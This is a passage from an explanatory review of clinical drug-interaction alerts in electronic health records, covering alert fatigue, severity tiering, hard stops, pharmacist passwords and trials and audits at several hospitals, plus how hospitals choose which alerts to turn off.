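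A chart review cited by Ancker and colleagues provides a better clue. Miller and colleagues (2011) studied responses to warfarin interaction alerts and found only one predictor of inappropriate overrides, the number of noncritical alerts that appeared at the same time. Because reviewers had judged these overrides to be mistakes, the result is harder to explain as sound judgment by clinicians. It suggests that clinicians may miss an important warning because it is mixed in with trivial ones.

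### Does attention fade over time?

If repeated exposure wears down attention, acceptance of a new alert should start high and then fall. Ancker and colleagues followed six newly introduced reminders, seen by 46 clinicians. Only a flu vaccination reminder for patients over 65 showed this pattern, probably because more patients had already had the vaccine elsewhere as the season went on. Acceptance of two others rose slowly for six months and then declined, and the remaining three showed no clear trend.

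Six reminders are too few to rule out desensitization, and none of them concerned drug interactions. The clinicians were also used to alerts by then, because the network had used electronic records since 2003. If they had already stopped paying attention to alerts in general, their response rate to a new one might have been low from the start, leaving little room for a decline.

Embi and Leonard (2012), in *Evaluating alert fatigue over time to EHR-based clinical trial alerts*, found that physicians responded to a smaller share of alerts over time. They followed 178 physicians for 36 weeks, during which the physicians received alerts about patients who might be suitable for a clinical trial. The response rate fell by 2.7% per time period, a decline very unlikely to be due to chance, but it was still between 30% and 40% at the end.

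Later accounts disagree about the length of a period. Ancker and colleagues give it as a week, while Fierce Healthcare's *EHR alerts help recruit patients for clinical trials* reports two weeks and a starting rate of about 50%. The end result settles the matter:

Two-week periods: 50% × 0.973¹⁸ ≈ 31%

One-week periods: 50% × 0.973³⁶ ≈ 19%

Only the first is in the range that Embi and Leonard report, so the decline was slow. After eight months, physicians still responded to about a third of the alerts.

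Unlike a warning about a dangerous drug pair, a trial recruitment alert poses no risk to the patient if the physician ignores it. After a few months, she may also have decided that the trial doesn't suit her patients.

Attention to drug alerts may fade further over longer periods. Van der Sijs and colleagues describe a Boston teaching hospital where the override rate for alerts about definite drug allergies rose from 49% to 73% in five years. Doctors may have become desensitized, or the allergy records may have filled with vague and outdated entries that made the alerts less accurate.

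### What clinicians say about their own clicks

Some clinicians admit to dismissing alerts without reading them. In a British survey that van der Sijs and colleagues cite, 22% of general practitioners said they had overridden interaction alerts without checking them. In a more recent survey, *Physicians’ Perspectives on Prescription Alerts*, 55% of physicians said they dismissed alerts without reading them, although 76% found alerts helpful. The questions and the doctors differed, so the two figures don't show that the problem has grown.

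Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026), in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, asked 20 junior doctors in Australia what alert fatigue is like. The doctors described three ways it happens:

- They don't notice the alert at all. This mainly affected non-interruptive alerts, but one doctor said that even with a pop-up about expiring prescriptions, "my eyes will gloss over it".
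- They recognise the type of alert from its title or layout and dismiss it without reading the rest.
- They read the alert and find it so unclear or awkward to deal with that it wears them out.

When the doctors dismissed an alert by its appearance, they often thought they were being efficient and didn't feel tired. They may have been right about the efficiency for familiar alerts, but the habit is dangerous because an important alert can look like a trivial one, as in San Francisco. Several doctors said allergy and interaction alerts looked alike or took extra time to tell apart.

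The interviews also help explain why Ancker and colleagues found no effect of yearly workload. The junior doctors said their fatigue came and went, and that ward rounds, night shifts and a backlog of tasks made it worse. The number of alerts bothered them mainly when the alerts were repetitive, irrelevant or simultaneous. Pagers, emails and phone calls also competed for their attention, and a study of alert logs would not count these.

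Doctors learn to dismiss alerts partly from their colleagues. New doctors watched colleagues click past alerts and asked them how to respond. Doctors also said they paid less attention when a senior colleague had told them what to prescribe, since the decision wasn't really theirs. Junior doctors might therefore ignore an alert from their first week, before they have seen enough false alarms to distrust it themselves.

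In interviews, doctors can't reliably report alerts they never noticed. Response times are also hard to interpret. Newton and colleagues point out that a doctor who closes an alert in one second may have recognised it correctly, and one who takes 20 seconds may be thinking carefully or struggling with the wording. Eye tracking at least records whether someone looked at the text. In *When an Alert is Not an Alert*, Reese, Kawamoto and colleagues (2018) used it with 10 pharmacists who verified 567 orders and then explained their thinking. That group is too small to establish how often alerts go unread, but a larger study could combine gaze recordings and interviews to separate habit from quick recognition.

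Another way to separate the explanations is to show different people the same alerts. In *Factors Influencing Health Care Professionals' Perceptions of Frequent Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts*, Biady, Lee and colleagues (2024) showed 20 doctors and pharmacists the 20 interaction alerts that appeared most often at an Australian teaching hospital. The software classed all 20 alerts as "major-contraindicated", its label for combinations to avoid. General practitioners were the most likely to find the alerts important and follow them, while hospital doctors were the most likely to call them irrelevant.

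Everyone saw the same wording, so wording alone can't explain the difference. The participants' reasons suggest that much of it came from judgments about their own patients. An anaesthetist routinely gives several anti-nausea drugs that can lengthen the QTc interval, and clicks past the alert almost every day. A general practitioner rarely starts such drugs and can't easily put the patient on a heart monitor. Both responses might be right. With only four hospital doctors and four general practitioners, though, a few individuals could also account for the difference.

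The participants also complained that the alert text was too long and too generic, and they wanted alerts to suggest a safer drug or name the monitoring required. One pharmacist objected that the word "major" doesn't distinguish harm to one patient in a hundred from harm to one in ten thousand. A doctor would need that number to judge well, so even overrides that look like misjudgment may result partly from the alert's design.

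### Defining alert fatigue

Researchers can't tell whether a remedy reduces alert fatigue unless they can measure fatigue. Ray and colleagues examined 22 systematic reviews of alerts and found only one that gave explicit criteria for deciding whether fatigue is present. That review, by Kane-Gill and colleagues (2017), used the number of alerts as a stand-in. But the number of alerts is a supposed cause of fatigue, so a hospital that halves its alerts hasn't shown that its doctors pay more attention to the rest.

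The other 21 reviews reported figures such as override rates without saying what level would count as fatigue. Ray and colleagues looked only at reviews, so individual studies may have defined fatigue better. Ancker and colleagues, for instance, set out in advance what overload and desensitization should look like in their data. But if the field had a standard definition, one would expect to find it in the reviews.

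Ray and colleagues suggest comparing override rates across types of alert. If clinicians override all types at a similarly high rate, fatigue is a likely cause, because they don't seem to be distinguishing between them. If the rates differ, clinicians are probably being selective, although they may be selecting badly. In one outpatient study, interaction alerts had the highest rate of inappropriate overrides but not the highest override rate overall. Ray and colleagues think those clinicians may have underestimated the severity of interactions in particular. In that case, stressing that severity might work better than reducing the number of alerts.

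The test is useful as a first look, but it can be wrong in both directions. The similarly high override rates for three groups of alerts in Leuven would suggest fatigue under this test, but careful doctors would also have overridden most alerts in each group. Even in the group where pharmacists gave advice most often, about 84% of the overrides needed none.

Different rates don't rule out inattention either. Ancker and colleagues mention probability matching, a tendency to respond to a signal about as often as it has proved worthwhile. An invented example shows why this is a problem for the test. Three doctors each see 100 alerts of type A, of which 10 are relevant, and 100 of type B, of which 50 are relevant:

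| Doctor | Type A overridden | Type B overridden | Relevant alerts missed, of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads every alert and judges it correctly | 90% | 50% | 0 |
| Overrides 90% of all alerts at random, unread | 90% | 90% | 54 |
| Overrides at random, unread, as often as each type is usually irrelevant | 90% | 50% | 34 |

The test identifies the second doctor but can't distinguish the first from the third. The third doctor has learned which type of alert is usually worth accepting but doesn't read the alerts, and so misses more than half of the relevant ones. The Australian junior doctors described something similar when they said they developed fatigue for particular types of alert.

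Ray and colleagues propose a stricter definition. They would first measure how often clinicians respond appropriately to alerts, whether by accepting or overriding them. Alert fatigue would then be a statistically significant, sustained fall from that baseline, after allowing for other causes such as a seasonal rise in workload. For example, if doctors respond appropriately to 80 of 100 alerts in the first three months and to 60 of 100 for the rest of the year, with the same kinds of patients and alerts, the 20-point fall would be the measure of their fatigue.

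This measure has a clear advantage over the override rate. When fewer patients need a flu vaccine late in the season, clinicians accept fewer reminders, but their responses are still appropriate, so the measure wouldn't count the decline as fatigue. It would also flag the third doctor in the table if she used to read her alerts.

The measure proposed by Ray and colleagues looks for a decline in how well clinicians respond to alerts, so it would miss those with no good baseline, such as a junior doctor who copies her colleagues' clicking from the start or hospital staff who have ignored alerts for a decade. It also requires someone to review charts repeatedly by the same criteria, which takes far more work than counting clicks. Ray and colleagues describe their proposal as hypothetical and say that researchers still need to test it, including whether the decline accompanies separate measures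 of overload, distrust and desensitization.

The proposal also defines fatigue by its effect on decisions, while many doctors use the word for how they feel. A doctor who reads all her alerts, responds correctly and ends the shift exhausted would show no fatigue on this measure. Newton and colleagues would count her as fatigued, and they recommend asking clinicians directly as well as analysing their clicks. They also found that some doctors start overriding alerts rapidly to avoid the effort of reading them, so her exhaustion could be an early sign that her responses are about to get worse.

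## Ranking alerts by severity and blocking the most dangerous orders

Tiering is meant to keep doctors from missing important alerts among trivial ones by making the important ones harder to override. The software shows mild interactions as a line of text, interrupts the doctor for more serious ones, and may refuse the order for the worst. Tiering only works if the ranking is right, and refusing an order can harm a patient who needs both drugs.

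### Who decides the level

Partners HealthCare introduced tiered alerts in 2001. *Presenting Drug Drug Interaction Alerts to Clinicians According to Severity Level* (Paterno, 2006) describes how they worked in its clinics. A committee assigned each drug pair to one of three levels. Level 1 was for pairs that nobody should take together, such as the erection drug sildenafil and a nitrate for chest pain. This alert disabled the button for continuing with the new order until the doctor agreed to stop the older drug. The software then wrote the stop order, which the doctor had to confirm. Level 2 alerts required only a reason. Level 3 alerts required no keystrokes, so they had to fit into the free space on the prescribing screen.

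In one year at 31 primary care practices, the software produced 16,603 alerts, of which 73 were Level 1 and 3,770 were Level 2. The other 12,760, more than three-quarters of the total, did not interrupt anyone.

Clinicians accepted 46% of the Level 2 alerts, compared with 9.2% of the interaction alerts in the three-state study. Paterno's study had no comparison group, so tiering may not be the reason for the higher rate. Clinicians accepted 100% of the Level 1 alerts because they could not override them. The log recorded only responses to alerts that interrupted clinicians, so it is unclear whether the Level 3 alerts, which did not interrupt them, had any effect.

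Clinicians accepted 110 of 260 alerts (42%) about warfarin with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, a Level 2 pair. Warfarin with levofloxacin was the most common Level 3 pair. A doctor who accepted the first alert by switching to levofloxacin would therefore see only a line of text about the new combination, although the patient would still need extra INR checks.

In *Criteria for assessing high-priority drug-drug interactions for clinical decision support*, Phansalkar, Desai and colleagues (2013) asked a panel from hospitals, database vendors, a regulator and a pharmacists' association what should make an interaction a high priority. The panel settled on five criteria: the severity of the harm, its probability, what the clinician would have to do about it, the patient's characteristics, and the strength of the evidence. The panelists thought probability mattered as much as severity but was harder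 to judge without knowing the patient.

One panelist argued that a drug pair should get a higher severity rating if the doctor has an easy alternative, because there is less reason to accept the risk. On that view, a pair's rating could change when a new drug comes on the market.

Phansalkar and colleagues also found no agreement on how many severity levels there should be or what each one means. The Veterans Affairs system used two, "critical" and "significant", while First DataBank used three. Even vendors with clear definitions seldom showed them to the doctors who got the alerts.

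Hospitals can therefore treat the same pair in opposite ways. Cornu, Phansalkar and colleagues (2018), in *High-priority and low-priority drug-drug interactions in different international Electronic Health Record systems*, compared five hospital and clinic systems in four countries, mostly with data from 2009 to 2012:

| Drug pair | Brussels database | Partners clinics | Birmingham, UK |
|---|---|---|---|
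| Amiodarone and chloroquine | Level 5 of 6: monitor as a precaution | Level 2: override with a reason | Level 1: hard stop |
| Febuxostat and azathioprine | Level 3: monitor or adjust treatment | Level 1: hard stop | Level 2: override with a password |
| Rifampin and atazanavir | Level 1: contraindicated | Level 3: information only | Level 2: override with a password |

A pair's level can also change within one system. In the Partners clinics in 2009, simvastatin with the antifungal ketoconazole was a Level 3 pair, which doctors could order without answering an alert. By 2011 it was a Level 1 pair, which they couldn't order at all.

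### A shared list of fifteen interactions

*High-priority drug–drug interactions for use in electronic health records* (Phansalkar, Desai and colleagues, 2012) presents the government-sponsored list that Fung and colleagues ran against real prescriptions. The list contains interactions that every system should warn about. An expert panel approved 15 of 31 candidates after considering the severity of the consequences, the ratings in several databases, the strength of the evidence, and whether doctors had other drugs to choose from.

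Most entries are pairs of drug classes. Six involve monoamine oxidase inhibitors, an older group of antidepressants that can cause dangerous reactions with other antidepressants, amphetamines, some opioid painkillers and the migraine drugs called triptans. Another covers any two drugs that lengthen the QT interval. The list therefore covers many more drug pairs than it has entries. *Evaluating drug-drug interaction information in NDF-RT and DrugBank* gives its size as 360 pairs of individual drugs, while Cornu and colleagues count 742 combinations.

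Warfarin with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole isn't on the list, although the interaction is well proven. Brian Strom, the University of Pennsylvania epidemiologist who led the trial of a nearly hard stop for this pair, called it "one of the very, very few drug interactions that have been shown to matter", according to Penn Medicine. The panel wanted combinations that doctors should avoid altogether, and some patients can take these two drugs safely if they have blood tests, so the pair is a poor candidate for a block.

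The five systems that Cornu and colleagues studied used the list very differently. The two at Partners had alerts for all 15 entries and hard stops for at least some drug pairs in 11 or 12 of them. Birmingham had hard stops in five entries, and Brussels and Seoul had none. The hospital in Brussels was reluctant to use hard stops.

Doctors overrode between 56.7% and 83.3% of the alerts they could override, even though all of these concerned high-priority interactions. In four of the five systems, 71 to 96% of the overrides came from one entry, which pairs statins (a group of cholesterol drugs) with drugs that slow their breakdown. Birmingham had only 20 hard stops and 18 other alerts in three years. Doctors there needed a password to override the 18, and they overrode 15.

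Cornu and colleagues conclude that overriding was too easy in most of the systems and that every system should have some hard stops, used sparingly. Their data don't really establish this, because they counted overrides without reviewing any charts, and a doctor may have had good reason to continue a statin at a low dose. The list may also be part of the problem, because an entry for a whole drug class includes pairs with very different risks.

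### A tiered and an untiered hospital

Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues (2009), in *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates*, compared tiered alerts with untiered ones, which the study of the clinics had not done. They used alert logs from February 2004 to February 2005 from two teaching hospitals that shared the same interaction-checking service. According to Paterno's earlier plan, these were Massachusetts General Hospital, which had tiered alerts, and Brigham and Women's Hospital, which didn't. At the Brigham, every alert interrupted the doctor, who could override any of them by typing a reason.

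| | Tiered hospital | Untiered hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 31,876 | 39,474 |
| Accepted, overall | 29% | 10% |
| Accepted, most severe | 100% | 34% |
| Accepted, moderately severe | 29% | 10% |

Doctors at the tiered hospital accepted 100% of the most severe alerts because hard stops made them give up one of the drugs, so the figure isn't evidence that tiering made them more attentive. *Tiered Inpatient DDI Acceptance Rates*, a slide from a 2007 meeting, labels the two figures as 100% with a hard stop and 34% without one. The 34% is more informative because it shows that doctors who were free to choose kept both drugs about two-thirds of the time. Paterno and colleagues worked from logs, so they couldn't tell how many of those doctors were right to do so.

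The moderately severe alerts are a fairer test, since doctors at both hospitals could override them. Acceptance was 19 percentage points higher with tiering. Doctors at the tiered hospital may have had less alert fatigue because fewer alerts interrupted them.

That may be true, but the study compared only two hospitals, without randomly assigning doctors or patients to them. The hospitals had different staff, patients and ordering software, any of which could have affected how doctors responded. With so many alerts, the gap is unlikely to be chance (p < 0.001), but tiering may not have caused it. Stronger evidence that it did would be a rise in acceptance at several hospitals after they introduced tiers, with no such rise at hospitals that hadn't.

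The Brigham later introduced tiers. In 2012, doctors there overrode 80.2% of the interruptive alerts that Cornu and colleagues counted and accepted about 20%. The two studies divided the alerts too differently to show whether acceptance improved from the earlier 10%. Cornu and colleagues counted only high-priority interactions, and doctors at the Brigham had accepted 34% of the most severe alerts even without tiers.

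In the three-state study, acceptance was only about three percentage points higher for high-severity alerts than for low-severity ones. Severity ratings alone may therefore have little effect on acceptance, and the number of interruptions or the effort needed to override an alert may matter more.

### Mandatory, warning and reminder in Shanghai

*Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger difference between severity levels. It analysed outpatient and emergency prescriptions from 2024 at an eye, ear, nose and throat hospital in Shanghai. The software flagged 123,914 prescriptions as "irrational", meaning they broke one of its rules. The researchers counted a prescription as intercepted if the hospital didn't issue it after the review.

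| Level | What the doctor had to do | Flagged | Intercepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder | Nothing | 52,146 | 0.99% |
| Warning | Revise the prescription or record a reason | 68,341 | 54.2% |
| Mandatory | Revise the prescription | 3,427 | 96.91% |

As in Boston, the result at the top level mostly reflects how the software works. The figure should have been 100%, because doctors weren't supposed to be able to issue these prescriptions without revising them. Yet 106 went through, and Tang and colleagues don't explain how.

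The pharmacists assigned different problems to warnings and reminders, so having to give a reason may explain only part of the gap in doctors' responses. Wrong doses, frequencies and quantities were mostly warnings, while drugs that didn't fit the patient's diagnosis were reminders. A wrong dose is often a slip that the doctor will gladly correct, but a doctor who prescribes a drug for an unusual purpose has probably done so deliberately. Interception was 67.8% for doses and frequencies and 1.7% for indications, and some of that difference would probably remain if both had the same kind of alert.

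One nasal spray shows how much the content of the alerts matters. The ordering software had a default dose of two sprays, meaning two in each nostril, which is right for adults but double the dose for children aged 3 to 11. The review software treated the two sprays as the total for both nostrils, so it did not flag the dose. After pharmacists corrected the rule in April 2024, flagged prescriptions for this spray rose from between two and four a month to 3,022 in May. Over the year, doctors corrected or dropped 85% of the flagged prescriptions.

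The hospital's overall interception rate rose from 22% in March to 40% in May, largely because its doctors were getting thousands of alerts about an obvious mistake. If all the alerts about the spray were warnings, the interception rate for the other warnings was about 43%, rather than 54.2%. Interception depends on both the alert's level and whether the doctor agrees that something is wrong.

Tang and colleagues don't report drug interactions as a separate category, so their results may not apply to interactions. A doctor who prescribes two interacting drugs often does so deliberately, which is more like prescribing for an unusual indication than ordering a default dose meant for another age group. The researchers also had no data on whether patients were better off.

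### Two trials in Philadelphia

Strom and his colleagues ran two randomised trials at teaching hospitals in Philadelphia. These trials avoided the main weakness of the Boston comparison because clinicians in both groups worked in the same wards with the same kinds of patients.

The better-known trial tested the nearly hard stop for warfarin with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. The researchers assigned 1,981 clinicians to either the new alert or the hospitals' standard practice. The alert blocked the second drug unless the clinician gave *Pneumocystis* prevention as the reason or phoned the pharmacist.

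Clinicians didn't reorder the drug within 10 minutes of the alert, which was the desired response, after 111 of 194 alerts in the intervention group (57.2%) and 20 of 148 in the control group (13.5%). The adjusted odds of reordering the drug were 0.12 times as high with the nearly hard stop (95% confidence interval 0.045 to 0.33), which is a large reduction even at the upper end of the interval.

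The trial began in August 2006 and ended early, in February 2007, because the researchers found that the alert had delayed treatment for four patients who needed it immediately. Two waited for trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole and two for warfarin. In Fierce Healthcare's *How hard or soft should a computerized physician order entry alert be?*, Strom said that the alert "worked extremely well, but putting it in place actually hurt people".

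The trial measured orders and didn't show how many bleeds the alert prevented. The 10-minute limit was also short enough that a clinician who gave up and ordered the same drug later that day would count as a success. Some doctors at Hokkaido University Hospital reordered flagged drugs in this way, so the 57.2% may overstate how many patients avoided the combination.

The other trial concerned warfarin prescribed with NSAIDs, painkillers such as ibuprofen that also raise the risk of bleeding. *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response* (Strom, Schinnar and colleagues, 2010) compared a commercial alert that clinicians could ignore with a customized one that made them pause and enter a specific reason before overriding it. Veeva's *Warfarin and non steroidal anti inflammatory drugs NSAID customized alert*, a copy of the trial's registry entry,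 gives the enrolment as 1,865 resident physicians and nurse practitioners.

Requiring a response made no detectable difference. Clinicians did not reorder the drug after 114 of 464 customised alerts (25%) and 154 of 560 passive ones (28%). The adjusted odds of an undesired order were 1.22 times as high with the customised alert, but the 95% confidence interval (0.69 to 2.16) includes both a modest benefit and a doubling of the odds.

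| | Nearly hard stop | Customised alert |
|---|---|---|
| Drug pair | Warfarin and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole | Warfarin and an NSAID |
| What the control group had | Standard practice | A passive commercial alert |
| What changed | The order stopped unless the clinician used one of two exits | The clinician had to enter a reason, and the order then continued |
| Desired responses, new alert and control | 57.2% and 13.5% | 25% and 28% |
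| Harm found | Four patients with delayed treatment | No reason to stop the trial |

In both trials, the researchers made the alert more demanding, but only the nearly hard stop kept the drug from reaching the patient if the clinician did nothing more. With the customised alert, a clinician could continue by typing a few words.

The trials involved different drugs, so they can't prove that this explains the different results. Clinicians may also worry less about an NSAID because they think of it as a routine painkiller. But the explanation fits evidence from Leuven, where "very severe" alerts also required a typed reason and doctors still overrode 88.2% of them.

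### A password from the pharmacist

Doctors at Hokkaido needed a pharmacist's password to override an alert about a contraindicated drug pair. They still went ahead in 111 of 170 cases, not counting repeats. The password changed every day, and Nasuhara and colleagues argue that nobody could override this alert through carelessness.

Alert fatigue is an unlikely explanation, because the hospital had about 550 doctors and logged 1,449 of these alerts that year, fewer than three per doctor. Most of the overrides were probably deliberate, and specialists do use some of the combinations on purpose. The most common was a statin with a fibrate, two cholesterol drugs that can damage muscle when taken together. Doctors continued with this pair 35 times and cancelled it 8 times. The alerts did stop some risky orders, including four for the antifungal voriconazole with the sleeping pill triazolam.

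One of the researchers searched the patients' records for up to 28 months after the prescriptions and found no incident from an interaction. With no incidents in 111 overrides, the true rate could still be as high as 2.7%, and the search could find only recorded incidents. But the result counts against turning these alerts into true hard stops, which would have blocked 111 prescriptions and prevented no recorded harm. The hospital had taken its list from official drug labels, which warned against all these combinations.

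The extra step didn't produce better explanations. Doctors could pick from reasons such as an emergency or a planned change of dose, but nearly all chose "others". The system also didn't record what the pharmacist and the doctor discussed, so it's unclear whether the phone call changed anyone's mind.

In 2019, Hussain, Reynolds and Zheng reviewed 39 studies of alert designs. The most common alternatives to an ordinary pop-up were tiering alerts by risk, offering shortcuts for common corrections, requiring a reason for overriding, and dividing the alerts between pharmacists and prescribers. Only dividing the alerts seemed to increase how often prescribers accepted the advice. The review is weak evidence against the other designs, because the studies measured acceptance in ways that are hard to compare. Its finding on required reasons is consistent with the NSAID trial, but its finding on tiering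 conflicts with the Boston comparison.

In Leuven, doctors accepted 79.2% of pharmacists' recommendations about drugs whose alerts they had just overridden. In Shanghai, pharmacists rejected 220 prescriptions for which doctors had overridden a warning, and the doctors accepted 160 (73%) of the rejections. Doctors have more reason to listen to a pharmacist than to an alert, because the pharmacist has usually looked at the patient's case and chosen to raise only the problems that matter.

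A hospital can rely on pharmacist review only as far as its pharmacists have time for it. The Shanghai software gave pharmacists 30 seconds to respond and issued the prescription automatically if they did not. They reviewed only 1,384 of the 123,914 flagged prescriptions, and about a fifth of those reviews timed out.

### When a block does more good than harm

A block makes a difference only when a doctor would have continued the order after an ordinary alert. It may prevent harm if the order is a mistake, but if the order is a justified exception, it delays or denies treatment that the patient needs.

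Let *q* be the share of justified exceptions among these orders. Let *B* be the average harm that the hospital prevents by blocking a mistake, and *D* the average harm that it causes by blocking a justified order. The net benefit per order is:

(1 − *q*) × *B* − *q* × *D*

This is positive if:

*q* < *B* ÷ (*B* + *D*)

If delaying a justified order does as much harm as blocking a mistaken one prevents, a block is worthwhile as long as fewer than half the orders are justified. If the delay does nine times as much harm, the limit falls to 10%.

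Chart reviews give some idea of *q*, although reviewers can call an override appropriate even if a delay would not have harmed the patient. Reviewers judged 45.4% of overrides appropriate in the study by Edrees and colleagues, 68.2% in the study by Slight and colleagues, and 96.8% in the study by Van De Sijpe and colleagues.

For *B*, the Boston intensive care study suggests that avoiding 100 inappropriate overrides would prevent at most about nine adverse drug events. There is no comparable estimate of *D*. The following table uses nine events per 100 mistakes for *B* and an invented value of ten equally serious events per 100 blocked exceptions for *D*. It applies them to 1,000 orders that doctors would have continued. The last column is for a nearly hard stop that lets 90% of the justified orders through without delay but also lets through 20% of the mistakes:

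| Justified orders | Events prevented by a hard stop | Events caused by a hard stop | Net benefit, hard stop | Net benefit, nearly hard stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 86 | 5 | 81 | 68 |
| 45% | 50 | 45 | 5 | 35 |
| 97% | 3 | 97 | −94 | −8 |

A true hard stop is the best option only when justified exceptions are rare. With exceptions at 45%, the nearly hard stop is much better, because most patients who need both drugs still get them. When nearly all the orders are justified, as in Leuven, both kinds of block do more harm than good. The table leaves out the time doctors and pharmacists spend on phone calls, and counting it would make the nearly hard stop look somewhat worse.

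Delaying some drugs is much more harmful than delaying others. A man taking nitrates is unlikely to be harmed by waiting for sildenafil, and hardly anyone needs both, so this pair suits a hard stop. It is harder to decide whether to block trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole for a patient on warfarin, because someone with *Pneumocystis* pneumonia may get much sicker while waiting for the antibiotic.

The Philadelphia trial allows a rough check for this pair. If clinicians in the intervention group had behaved like the control group, they would have refrained from reordering after about 26 of the 194 alerts. They actually refrained after 111, so the nearly hard stop prevented about 85 orders. It also delayed treatment for four patients. Suppose each order was for a different patient and a delay is as bad as a serious bleed. The alert would then have prevented as much harm as it caused if the combination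 would have led to a serious bleed in 4 of those 85 patients, or 4.7%.

The break-even bleeding rate is very uncertain. With only four delays observed, the expected number could plausibly be anywhere from one to ten, which puts the break-even rate between about 1% and 12%. Studies of this interaction report relative risks, so they don't show whether the bleeding rate in these patients was above or below the break-even rate. The researchers had good reason to stop the trial, since they knew that patients were missing urgent treatment and could only presume that others had avoided a bleed. But the trial doesn't show that the alert did more harm than good.

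Software errors also justify some overrides. In *System-Wide, Electronic Health Record–Based Medication Alerts for Appropriate Prescribing*, a pilot trial of alerts about newer anticoagulants in 2022 and 2023, 16 of 243 alerts (6.6%) were false because the software had incomplete data. The researchers also had to fix mistakes in the design or operation of the alerts for two of the situations covered. A doctor can dismiss an ordinary alert caused by such an error in a few seconds, but a hard stop would delay a correct prescription.

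A hospital can estimate *q* before blocking any orders by running the alert in its ordinary form and reviewing a sample of the overrides. Harm from delays is harder to detect because it appears only after the block is in place, and the log doesn't record it. If the Philadelphia researchers had counted only the orders clinicians gave up, they could have recorded the delayed treatments as successes.

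## Turning alerts off and filtering them by patient data

A hospital can also stop showing an alert, either entirely or only under stated conditions, such as when the patient has had a recent normal blood test. Researchers call this suppression. A doctor may then go ahead with a dangerous order that the alert would have stopped. This harm is hard to detect because a suppressed alert doesn't produce an override to review.

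### Choosing candidates

Hospitals usually look first at the alerts that doctors override most, because a few interactions cause most of the interruptions. Van der Sijs, Mulder and van Gelder studied override logs and found that the top 20 interactions accounted for 76% of all interaction overrides.

Someone then has to review each candidate. Phansalkar, van der Sijs and colleagues (2012) used an expert panel in *Drug–drug interactions that should be non-interruptive in order to reduce alert fatigue*. The candidates came from six months of logs from an academic medical center, where 4,077 drug pairs had produced 158,794 alerts. The panel assessed the 49 most frequent pairs and decided that 33 didn't need interruptive alerts, according to Fierce Healthcare. Those 33 made up less than 1% of the pairs but produced 36% of the alerts, or about 57,000.

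One of the 33 was iron with thyroid hormone. Iron reduces absorption of the hormone, and the usual remedy is to take the two several hours apart, which doesn't require a doctor to stop in the middle of an order. The panel wanted this information to stay on the screen without requiring a response, which is safer than removing it. The 36% is a projection from past logs, so it doesn't show whether doctors would pay more attention to the remaining alerts, or whether more patients would take their iron and thyroid tablets together.

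*The Overriding of Computerized Physician Order Entry (CPOE) Drug Safety Alerts* similarly estimates that its recommended changes, refining 14 alerts and turning off four, would eliminate 32% of the irrelevant alerts.

Which alerts to turn off also depends on the ward. NEJM Journal Watch describes a Dutch study in which intensive care doctors and pharmacists considered only 62% of potential interaction alerts relevant to their patients. A hospital could hide the other 38% in intensive care and keep them elsewhere, if its software allows. It could also show some warnings only on request. Bauer and colleagues report that at Erlangen, the results of several types of check never appear as pop-ups, and doctors see them by pressing a check button.

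### Twenty-four interviews in Rotterdam

Van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2008), in *Turning Off Frequently Overridden Drug Alerts*, looked for alerts that a whole hospital could safely turn off. The software at Erasmus could turn an alert off only for everyone.

The researchers took all 1,963 interaction overrides from October 2005 and selected 24 alerts that doctors had overridden more than ten times each. These accounted for 72% of the overrides. They showed screenshots of the alerts to six internists, six cardiologists, six surgeons and six hospital pharmacists, and asked whether the hospital could turn each alert off without endangering patients.

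All 24 people did not agree to turn off any of the alerts. The closest was an alert about insulin with a selective beta-blocker (a heart drug), which 13 of them would have removed. Van der Sijs gives the votes for each alert, and five of them show how the groups differed:

| Interaction alert | Overrides in the month | Internists for removal | Cardiologists | Surgeons | Pharmacists | Total of 24 |
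|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE inhibitor and diuretic | 312 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Selective beta-blocker and insulin | 160 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 6 | 13 |
| Two drugs that lengthen the QT interval | 154 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ACE inhibitor and potassium-saving diuretic | 112 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 6 | 9 |
| Potassium and potassium-saving diuretic | 41 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 11 |

The QT alert was the third most overridden in the hospital, but none of the respondents wanted it turned off. They considered the interaction serious and said that doctors couldn't easily guess it from the types of drug involved. A hospital that chose which alerts to turn off by override count alone would have removed it.

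Requiring a majority vote instead of the stricter unanimous one wouldn't have helped much. Only three alerts had at least half the respondents in favor of turning them off, and together they accounted for 244 overrides, about 12% of the month's total.

The potassium alerts show why agreement was so difficult. Each group of doctors was probably right about its own patients. Both combinations can raise a patient's potassium enough to disturb the heart rhythm, and the Dutch database gives them its highest severity rating. Internists and cardiologists measure potassium routinely, so they often wanted these alerts off. The surgeons admitted that they didn't measure it routinely, and they wanted to keep the alerts.

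People disagreed about other alerts for different reasons. Cardiologists sometimes combine a beta-blocker with verapamil to slow the heart, but another doctor might do so by mistake. Doctors in different specialties may also prescribe the two drugs in a pair. A urologist may prescribe an alpha-blocker for an enlarged prostate to a patient whose internist prescribed a beta-blocker, and neither doctor may know the other's drug well.

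Letting each doctor choose wouldn't solve this, because the doctors who most need an alert may be the first to turn it off. The interviews give some support for that worry. Eight residents made 83 requests to turn alerts off, about ten each, while ten specialists made 76, fewer than eight each. One surgical resident misunderstood a warning about the order in which a patient starts two drugs and so dismissed it.

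That warning concerned the most overridden combination, an ACE inhibitor with a diuretic. A patient already on a diuretic can have a severe drop in blood pressure after starting an ACE inhibitor. Adding the diuretic second doesn't require the same precautions. The Dutch database records which sequence is dangerous, but several hospital systems couldn't use that information and warned about both sequences. A rule that checked the start dates could have prevented many of the 312 overrides while keeping the useful warnings.

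### Raising the threshold in Baltimore

Reviewing alerts one by one takes a lot of work. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) describes a simpler method used at Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center, a 400-bed hospital in Baltimore. Until January 2014, the hospital's software showed alerts for interactions that First DataBank rated intermediate or severe. The hospital then raised the threshold so that doctors saw alerts only for severe interactions, including those rated contraindicated.

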